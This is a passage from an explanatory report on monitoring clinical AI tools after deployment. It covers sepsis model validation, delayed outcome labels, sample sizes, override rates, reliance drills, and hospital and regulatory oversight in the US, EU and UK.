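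A tool's measured accuracy can also depend on which predictions researchers count. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes results for 77,000 patients. When researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from doctors' suspicions, since they order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

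The model also shows how alerts can change when the mix of patients changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and many of the extra alerts may have been right, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

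Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so it does much more than detect cases that doctors already suspect.

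It is still far from a tool that staff could rely on without checking:

- To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.
- At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.
- The 60% leaves out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

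Reports about "the Epic model" often mix up its versions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies in the analysis covered its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to applying the result to the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

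Epic's separate model for children performed poorly in a study that TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reported in October 2026. Among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were right. Epic objects that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis, and cites a hospital where children with sepsis received fluids faster after it introduced the model. The article also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, but sepsis was so rare that a program that never sent an alert would have scored 99.9%.

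### When the truth is late, partial or altered

To measure accuracy, a hospital has to know which patients had the disease. In breast screening, finding this out can take years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the English test of Google's mammography software mentioned earlier, followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed. A hospital that waited this long would learn in 2030 how well its software had worked in early 2027.

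*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how late outcome data can delay an alarm about a tool's declining performance. In a simulation of a mental health tool, the share of positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. An alarm went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were known immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With a month's delay, it never went off, but the simulation covered only about 34 days, which left little time for it to do so.

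One remedy is to track an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. This can reveal problems sooner, but it will miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

Doctors also tend to investigate the patients the AI flags and send the others home. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and further tests show that 60 of them have the disease. If nobody tests the other 900, the hospital knows of no missed cases, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

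The hospital could instead test a random 90 of the 900. If it finds one patient with the disease, it can estimate that there are ten in the whole group:

estimated sensitivity = 60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

But this estimate depends heavily on a single patient. With no cases among the 90, it would have been 100%, and with two it would have been 75%. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 98%. If the hospital tested 450 patients and found five cases, the estimate would still be 86%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 76% to 92%.

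A third difficulty is that successful advice can make the AI look wrong. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. In the following invented example, doctors treat everyone the AI flags and prevent 30 cases of sepsis.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
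| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 99% |

The AI is equally good in both columns, but a more effective treatment would make it look even worse in the second. A hospital that judged the tool by the second column might retrain or abandon it even though it was saving lives.

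Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction, which in this example means adding the prevented cases back:

corrected positive predictive value = (20 + 30) / 100 = 50%

corrected sensitivity = (20 + 30) / (20 + 30 + 10) = 83%

Nobody can observe the 30 prevented cases, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors give it since the tool arrived. If doctors treat 60 more patients and treatment prevents sepsis in half of them, the estimate is 30. In simulations, the corrected values were close to the true ones. But the method relies on the untestable assumption that researchers have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. It also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15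 minutes.

A simpler solution is to hide the AI's output for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once doctors depend on the tool. It is easier to justify in the first months, when nobody knows whether the tool helps.

Alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counted patients as septic only if they showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert may then be counted as correct. The share of patients recorded as having sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version of the tool came into use, which suggests that this effect was small.

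### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect knowledge of who was ill, a hospital needs a lot of patients to detect a decline. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of patients with the disease it needs is:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller declines need far more patients:

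| Fall in sensitivity | Patients with the disease | Scans if 10% are ill | Scans if 1% are ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 860 | 8,600 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 3,160 | 31,600 |

A hospital that does 100 of these scans a day would need almost three months to collect 8,600 of them. In that time the software would miss about 17 patients instead of 9. These figures also assume the hospital knows the original sensitivity was exactly 90%. If it has to estimate this from its own earlier patients, it needs about 200 patients with the disease from each period.

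Declines are harder to detect in subgroups. If a minority makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital needs 86,000 scans to detect the same decline in that group. In the New York study, the sepsis model caught only 22% of cases in Black children. If 50 of the 189 children with sepsis were Black, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 36%, so the result would be worrying but not conclusive. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%.

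### What each method can detect

Because accuracy is slow to measure, hospitals also track things they can count immediately. Mayo's team plots weekly numbers on control charts, a method from manufacturing that shows the average and the limits of expected random variation. If a program normally flags 10% of 400 scans a week, the usual limits are 5.5% and 14.5%, and a week outside them is a reason to investigate.

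Such a chart catches sudden failures well but gradual ones slowly. If the true rate rose to 12%, the weekly rate would take about four months on average to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the methods listed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, adds up small deviations from week to week. If it left out the first percentage point of each week's excess and sounded an alarm when the rest added up to four points, it would detect the same change in about five weeks, but it would also raise more false alarms.

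Neither chart shows whether the flags are right, because a program that misses more cancers and marks more harmless spots can keep flagging 10% of scans.

Hospitals can also compare current inputs with the data the tool was trained on. Mayo's system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before. This requires no diagnoses and can give a warning before anyone is harmed. However, in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tests of all 22 inputs gave no reliable signal while the tool's predictions got worse. Inputs can also change without affecting accuracy. For example, a new scanner may produce different images on which the tool works just as well. Tracking more features isn't always better, because detecting a change among them takes larger samples (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*,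 2025).

Random audits measure accuracy more directly. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. It describes incident reports as insufficient because staff report few problems with medical devices. An audit finds errors that nobody suspected, but as the example of the 90 patients shows, it has to be large when missed cases are rare. The auditors will also miss some of the same disease that the AI missed.

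In shadow running, software processes real patients' data but clinicians don't see the results. Nobody acts on the output, so it can't lead to treatment that obscures whether a prediction was right. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that requires this step before any model's results reach clinicians. When Google's mammography software ran this way on 9,266 cases at 12 English sites, the researchers found that the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold. A hospital can also run an updated version in the background before switching to it. But shadow running can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool, and it can't detect drift after the tool goes live unless the hospital repeats the shadow run.

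LLMs could make audits much cheaper by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which the hospital can compare with the AI's findings. But *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) showed in a simulation that small errors in these labels can badly distort the results. For example, a perfect diagnostic program might be tested on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. If an LLM labels all 100 correctly but also labels 90 of the 900 healthy patients as ill, the program appears to have missed 90 of 190 cases, and its measured sensitivity is 53%. (The paper's abstract links this figure to an LLM that labels roughly 95% of healthy patients correctly, but its results and the arithmetic fit 90%.) When only 1% of patients are ill, even an LLM that labels 99% of the healthy ones correctly would make the perfect program appear to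 miss half of all cases.

A constant error of this kind would matter less for detecting drift, because the hospital could still see whether the measured figure changed. But an update to the LLM could change the error, and the hospital could mistake that for a decline in the diagnostic program's performance. The reports are also incomplete. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) found almost no agreement on signs of an enlarged heart between labels taken from chest X-ray reports and experts' readings of the images, mostly because the reports did not mention the heart's size.

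*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which staff inspect the cases where the LLM's label and the AI's prediction differ. This catches many labelling errors, but not those where both are wrong in the same way.

That weakness is especially serious when one LLM grades another's free-text answers. A hospital may have no other affordable way to check thousands of chatbot replies or draft notes, and a grader can readily detect a dose that contradicts a guideline it has been given. But it may make the same factual errors as the model it grades, and it can't detect that a note leaves out a patient's chest pain unless it has a recording of the visit. Clinicians should therefore grade a random sample themselves, including answers that the LLM passed.

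### Why override rates are ambiguous

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians reject an AI's output, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes this override rate in its list of possible indicators. It is tempting to read a low rate as a sign of a good tool. But the same rate can come from very different behaviour, as in these two invented hospitals, where the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases:

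| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right outputs overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 |

The last row assumes that clinicians who override a wrong output reach the right answer. Hospital A's clinicians are very good at spotting errors, while hospital B's override one output in ten whether it is right or wrong.

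The records can also be misleading. At Mayo, radiologists can accept, reject or send back some results in an image viewer, but they can also use a result without clicking anything. Cook and colleagues once traced a sudden peak in these responses to a new user who was responding to the wrong program's results.

A change in the override rate is still a good reason to investigate. If the rate doubles in a month, either the tool or the people using it have probably changed. To find out which, the hospital has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including some in which the clinician accepted the tool's output.

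### Testing the clinician with planted errors

In *reliance drills*, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and records whether users notice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare these drills to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees. The organisation doesn't have to write the mistakes by hand, since a short instruction was enough to make the LLM GPT-4o mini confidently attribute a heart sound to a narrowed valve when the right answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

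Their medical example is an AI that drafts replies to patients' emails. In about one email in 1,000, the LLM adds a small but important medical error as a test. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system blocks it and points out the error. Investigators plan what kind of error to use and how to prevent harm. Afterwards, they check for unintended effects and explain the test to the doctor. Doctors who keep missing errors might take a course, while widespread failures could lead the hospital to redesign the process or remove the AI.

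In a drill, the hospital already knows the right answer, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes or for the AI to make a mistake of its own. Drills also test doctors at work, under their usual time pressure, which experiments like Qazi's can't do.

The most obvious objection to live drills is that a hospital would be deliberately giving doctors false medical information. Blocking the email protects the patient who would have received it, but the doctor may already have acted on the error in another way, such as by changing a prescription. A stroke team, for example, should never receive a false "no bleed" message as a drill. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings are too dangerous for live drills and suggest a separate training environment for them. Training there is safer, but doctors who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

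Hunter and colleagues also acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to use AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor, or make them reject good advice. The last risk is serious because clinicians already reject a lot of good advice. A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so a hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct, unaltered drafts. If drills make doctors check more, the extra checks may not be worthwhile.

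A failed drill does not prove over-reliance either. A doctor who misses a planted error about a rare drug may not have known the right answer, in which case they would have done no better without the AI. As in the experiments, planted errors may also differ from the errors the AI actually makes.

No trial has yet shown that drills work. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, only some of whom would get feedback on one or two planted errors during a test.

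Drills would be a poor way to judge individual doctors. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If the doctor caught nine of the 12 errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. Two hundred such doctors would face about 2,400 drills a year, which is probably enough for the hospital to detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 80% to 75% from one year to the next.

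## Who monitors clinical AI: hospitals, manufacturers and regulators

Audits, control charts and drills all need someone with the time to run them and the authority to act on the results. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly taken on validating, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI. Laws usually exist in these cases, but they don't make clear who is responsible for what. One of Agyei's examples is an algorithm that estimated patients' risk from the cost of their care and so disadvantaged Black patients.

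### One tool's path through a hospital

Suppose the emergency department in the night-shift example asks for software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. A careful hospital might handle the request like this:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The department describes the problem and names a senior clinician to own the tool | AI oversight committee |
| Local validation | Data scientists run the software on the hospital's own past scans | Committee, advised by radiologists |
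| Silent trial | The software reads new scans, but clinicians don't see the results | Committee |
| Go-live | The committee sets out which patients the tool is for, what staff may not use it for, and which results would trigger a reassessment | Committee |
| Scheduled review | The owner reports on accuracy, subgroups, incidents and software changes | Owner, or the committee if results cross a limit |
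| Suspension | Staff switch the tool off and return to the old procedure | Senior radiologist at once; committee decides whether it returns |

Much of this follows *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, which proposes a similar process for heart tests. It recommends that the hospital keep its own record of which software version is running, because the earlier validation may no longer hold after a vendor's update. Duke University's health system runs a well-documented programme of this kind, ABCDS Oversight. Each algorithm there goes through development, silent evaluation, effectiveness testing and then general use, with a review between stages.

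The hospital should set the limits before the software goes into use, because a year later the stroke team will have arranged its work around the software, and the department head who asked for it may find reasons to tolerate a decline in its performance.

Someone on duty also needs the power to suspend a tool. Suppose the hospital does 100 head scans a day, of which 4 show a bleed, and a faulty update cuts the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If only the committee can suspend the software, and it meets monthly and has just met, the software will miss about 12 extra bleeds before the next meeting. Radiologists may catch some of them, but perhaps too late. In its radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a team of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers the authority to restrict or suspend a tool, or to require retraining. It also warns that averages can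 hide clinically important errors, so the team should look at individual missed bleeds as well as totals.

Suspending the software also carries risks, because urgent scans no longer move to the front of the night radiologist's queue and staff may have forgotten how they used to identify them. The hospital therefore needs a fallback procedure that staff have practised.

A chatbot that reads patients' records needs a different programme because it has no single accuracy figure. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one that combines controlled experiments, scoring against a tested rubric, feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper describes this programme as a rare example with real data, and argues that hospitals can't wait for complaints or occasional audits to reveal poor quality. One study of AI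 note-takers that it cites covered 8,527 patient visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

### How many hospitals check their tools

The best figures on local evaluation come from a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and September 2024. In Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, such as sepsis scores, in their electronic records. Those hospitals reported how many of their models they had evaluated on their own patients' data:

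| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About 3% of hospitals reported doing no evaluation after launch. The 18% that didn't know are more worrying, because the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, the hospital is unlikely to have a working system for suspending them.

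Hospitals seem to be improving. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses the same measure in both years and finds that the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most models rose from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. The often-quoted 2023 figures of 61% and 44%, from a University of Minnesota research brief, are not comparable with the 82% and 74% in the table, which include hospitals that evaluated only a few models.

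The survey doesn't measure the quality of monitoring. A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" if someone looks at a vendor's dashboard once a year. Several entities shared accountability for evaluation at 74% of hospitals, and four entities shared it at a quarter of hospitals. Sharing accountability can provide independent checks, but each entity may also assume that another is monitoring the models.

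Other sources report weaker oversight. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a guide written with AI assistance, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of their AI tools. Without an inventory, a committee may overlook tools that need review. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) states that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. This doesn't contradict the hospital survey, which covered a different group of tools and counted any monitoring, robust or not.

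*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. This goes further than the evidence, because a paper about a tool's launch may not mention what happened afterwards, and 12 published projects are not a representative sample of hospitals. Still, the omission from all 12 studies is telling, since it suggests that the research teams either had no such mechanism or did not think it worth describing.

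Hospitals also use much more AI now than when they answered the 2024 survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded visits, at 73% of hospitals, while 34% used AI to write discharge summaries and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The figures for local evaluation do not cover any of these tools.

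### Why independent hospitals fall behind

In Chang and colleagues' data, a hospital's size makes less difference to monitoring than whether it belongs to a larger group:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Evaluated accuracy of all or most models | Evaluated bias | Monitored after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Over 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
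| Part of a group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A small hospital in a group can probably use the group's data scientists, while an independent one has to hire its own. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, lists a lack of trained staff, money and infrastructure among the barriers, and says staff turnover makes them worse. It cautions that the studies do not establish cause and effect. Hospitals with money may be more likely both to join a group and to evaluate their models.

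Only 37% of independent hospitals had any predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in groups. About 23% of all independent hospitals therefore used predictive AI without confirming that they monitored most of it, compared with about 33% of group hospitals. Most patients exposed to an unmonitored model may well be in large, modern hospital systems.

Even with enough money, a small hospital has too few patients to detect quickly that an AI tool has become less accurate. Suppose it does 5 head scans a day and 4% of them show a bleed, which is about 73 bleeds a year. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 86 patients with bleeds, so the hospital would need about 14 months. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their results could do it in about three weeks.

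A registry can do this pooling. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body for radiologists, runs one called Assess-AI. Participating sites submit AI results and information from the radiologists' reports, so they can track how often the two agree and compare themselves with other sites. However, if the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry will record them as agreeing.

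### What US rules require

The FDA's authority depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
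- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

The bleed detector fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline and shows the relevant passage may meet all four.

The last condition substitutes case-level review for regulation, since software can escape FDA oversight on the assumption that a clinician will be able to check it. That assumption is reasonable for a dose rule with a citation, but less so for a long LLM answer that a doctor reads between patients. The physicians in Chanda's experiment could also review the basis for the answers, yet they accepted many wrong ones that looked well sourced.

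According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the Epic sepsis model reached hospitals as decision-support software without FDA clearance, which left the hospitals to oversee it. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled early in 2026 that it would loosen its oversight of some categories of decision-support software. Hospitals will probably then have to oversee more tools on their own.

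When software is regulated as a medical device, its manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits hip implants better than software that could be improved every month. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

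The maker of the bleed detector might, for example, get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%. This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner. But an update can pass the manufacturer's test and still do worse at one hospital, or make the alert threshold used there unsuitable. Hospitals need to know when an update arrives so that they can repeat at least part of their validation.

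Once a device is in use, US rules rely heavily on reports of harm. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths that a device may have caused, and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. For most cleared AI devices, the rules impose no general duty to keep measuring accuracy.

Incident reports are a poor way to find a decline in the software's accuracy. If the software misses a bleed that a tired radiologist also misses, the hospital will probably treat the miss as a human error.

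The FDA has recognised this problem in two documents, though neither creates a duty to monitor. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI covers both evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, and was open for comment until 19 October, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

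### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act gives explicit duties to hospitals as well as manufacturers. It treats AI as "high-risk" if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, which includes most diagnostic software. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
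- **Article 26** covers "deployers", such as hospitals. As Cognizant explains, they must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- **Article 72** requires manufacturers to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.
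- **Article 73** requires them to report serious incidents. Under Article 26, a hospital that identifies one must tell the manufacturer and the authorities.

Manufacturers already have to monitor their products under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act lets them combine that monitoring with the monitoring it requires. Hospitals have far fewer duties under device law, so the AI Act changes more for them. The Act requires overseers to have authority and competence, similar to the conditions for useful review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed. It doesn't require that overseers have enough time, which the radiologist with 90 scans lacked.

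The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year. The following month, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital's duties would then depend much more on future changes to device law. A hospital signing a five-year contract now would be wise to include in it access to logs, notice of updates and a right to suspend the tool.

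In the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. So far, manufacturers have most of the legal responsibility for monitoring. Since June 2025, those selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products, and must report serious incidents within 15 days. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to find out how rules could fit products that are hard to test in the usual way. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care.

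### Accreditation

In the United States, private bodies have tried to fill some of the gap in oversight. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued joint guidance in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements, which include governance, ongoing quality monitoring, bias assessment and voluntary reporting of AI safety events.

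According to the guidance described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring, test tools regularly, and ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can help validate it locally. A hospital may also pay a vendor to do the monitoring. This could help a hospital with no data scientists, but a vendor has little reason to look hard for faults in its own product. The hospital should therefore at least choose which cases the vendor examines.

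The Joint Commission followed this in 2026 with a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. It covers a hospital's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It does not cover individual tools. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

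A certified hospital can therefore still run a poor sepsis model, though certification should make it more likely that someone notices. A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive that hospitals at any stage of maturity can adopt the programme. They may be able to, but hospitals that already have a committee and data scientists will find it much easier and, because the programme is voluntary, will tend to join first.

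Certification adds to the many policies that already cover health AI. TechTarget's *Health AI governance is growing, but lacks unified policy frameworks* describes an index of 240 such policies, most of them advisory, from more than 100 bodies. The policies with the most force are mainly state laws. KFF reports that California, for example, now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. This requirement protects doctors who want to reject an output, but it doesn't show whether the tool has got worse.

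### Outputs that nobody monitors

These arrangements work best when a manufacturer sells a tool for a stated medical purpose and a hospital buys and installs it, and worst when a doctor consults a general-purpose LLM on their own account.

| Tool | FDA review | Whether the hospital can monitor it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchased bleed detector | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the outputs and final diagnoses |
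| Guideline-based decision support | Often none | Yes |
| AI that drafts visit notes | Usually none | Partly, if it keeps recordings to compare with the notes |
| General LLM on a doctor's own account | None, if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use | No |

Suppose a hospital doctor uses a phone to ask such an LLM how to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys, then prescribes the suggested dose, which is too high. The hospital has no record of the question, so the prescription looks like any other mistake. The company has the question but doesn't know what happened to the patient. If the company changes the model the next week and the error becomes more common, nobody would be able to notice.

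European law doesn't clearly settle who must monitor an LLM that a doctor uses at work. The doctor might count as a deployer under the AI Act, which excludes only personal, non-professional use. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on the purpose for which the provider supplies the system, and the provider of a general chatbot can state that it isn't for diagnosis or treatment.

Stanford Medicine describes OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, as a dominant player in point-of-care decisions and a sign that doctors often bypass the hospital's IT department. A March 2026 poll of 355 American clinicians, reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, found that 48% used generative AI at work every day, while 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. Some of the others probably had a policy they hadn't heard of and so couldn't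 follow.

Even the policies that clinicians knew about often covered little. Only 35% of the clinicians who knew of one (roughly 9% of everyone polled) said it covered how to check an output's accuracy, and 22% (roughly 6% of everyone polled) said it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools.

A hospital can't easily enforce a ban on using these services on a doctor's own phone, and a ban would deprive some patients of a useful second opinion. A better option is to offer an approved LLM that is at least as good and easier to use, for example because it can already read the patient's record. The hospital can then keep the questions and answers, have clinicians grade a random sample, and test each new version before staff use it. This won't capture all use, and if the approved model falls a year behind the public ones, as hospital software often does, doctors will have good reason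 to return to the public ones.

### Central or local monitoring

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that an AI needs to be validated in the place where people use it, and that he didn't know of a single US health system that could do this (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). If he was right on both counts, just telling hospitals to validate their tools would produce paperwork without real validation.

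The hospital survey suggests that many hospitals do some monitoring, but probably not all that Califf had in mind. IHI, a health care improvement organisation, distinguishes a model's statistical performance from its effect on patients, such as fewer deaths or readmissions. Measuring the effect on patients means linking predictions to what later happened, which takes so much more work that few hospitals could do it for every tool.

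One argument for central monitoring is that it would reduce repeated work. If 1,000 hospitals each spend 100 hours validating the same bleed detector, they use about 50 years of full-time work. A manufacturer, regulator or registry could do the common part once and do it better. It would also have enough cases to detect small declines in performance and rare errors, and it would cover hospitals with no data scientists. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often opens the way for sales worldwide, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested the tool on local patients. Hospitals there may depend even more on someone else's monitoring.

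The argument for monitoring by hospitals is that many faults are specific to one site. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds in different health systems, and no central body could have chosen them without local data. Hospital staff also know when equipment such as a scanner has been replaced, and they can switch a tool off the same day.

Pooled results can hide a fault at one hospital. Suppose 50 hospitals of equal size use the bleed detector, and a new scanner cuts its sensitivity at one of them from 90% to 70%. The average falls only to 89.6%. If a faulty update cuts sensitivity to 80% everywhere, the drop will be obvious in the pooled data within days, but a small hospital using only its own data may take more than a year to detect it.

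A registry could look for both by tracking the average and comparing each hospital with the others. With 73 bleeds a year, the affected hospital would have enough cases within about four months to reveal a fall to 70%. But if the registry tests 50 hospitals in each round, with a 5% false-alarm risk for each, it will wrongly flag two or three of them on average. Someone at each flagged hospital then has to look at the scans and find out what, if anything, changed.

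Hospitals need both central and local monitoring. A central body is better placed to test new versions, pool results and detect shared faults. The hospital has to set its thresholds, investigate its own warnings and keep the power to suspend a tool. The Stanford brief describes an Ensemble Monitoring Model that could reduce the work of local monitoring. It estimates how uncertain a bleed detector's result is for each scan, so the radiologist gets a warning at the time and the hospital gets a running measure of performance. This doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, but it could miss errors that the monitoring models share with the detector.

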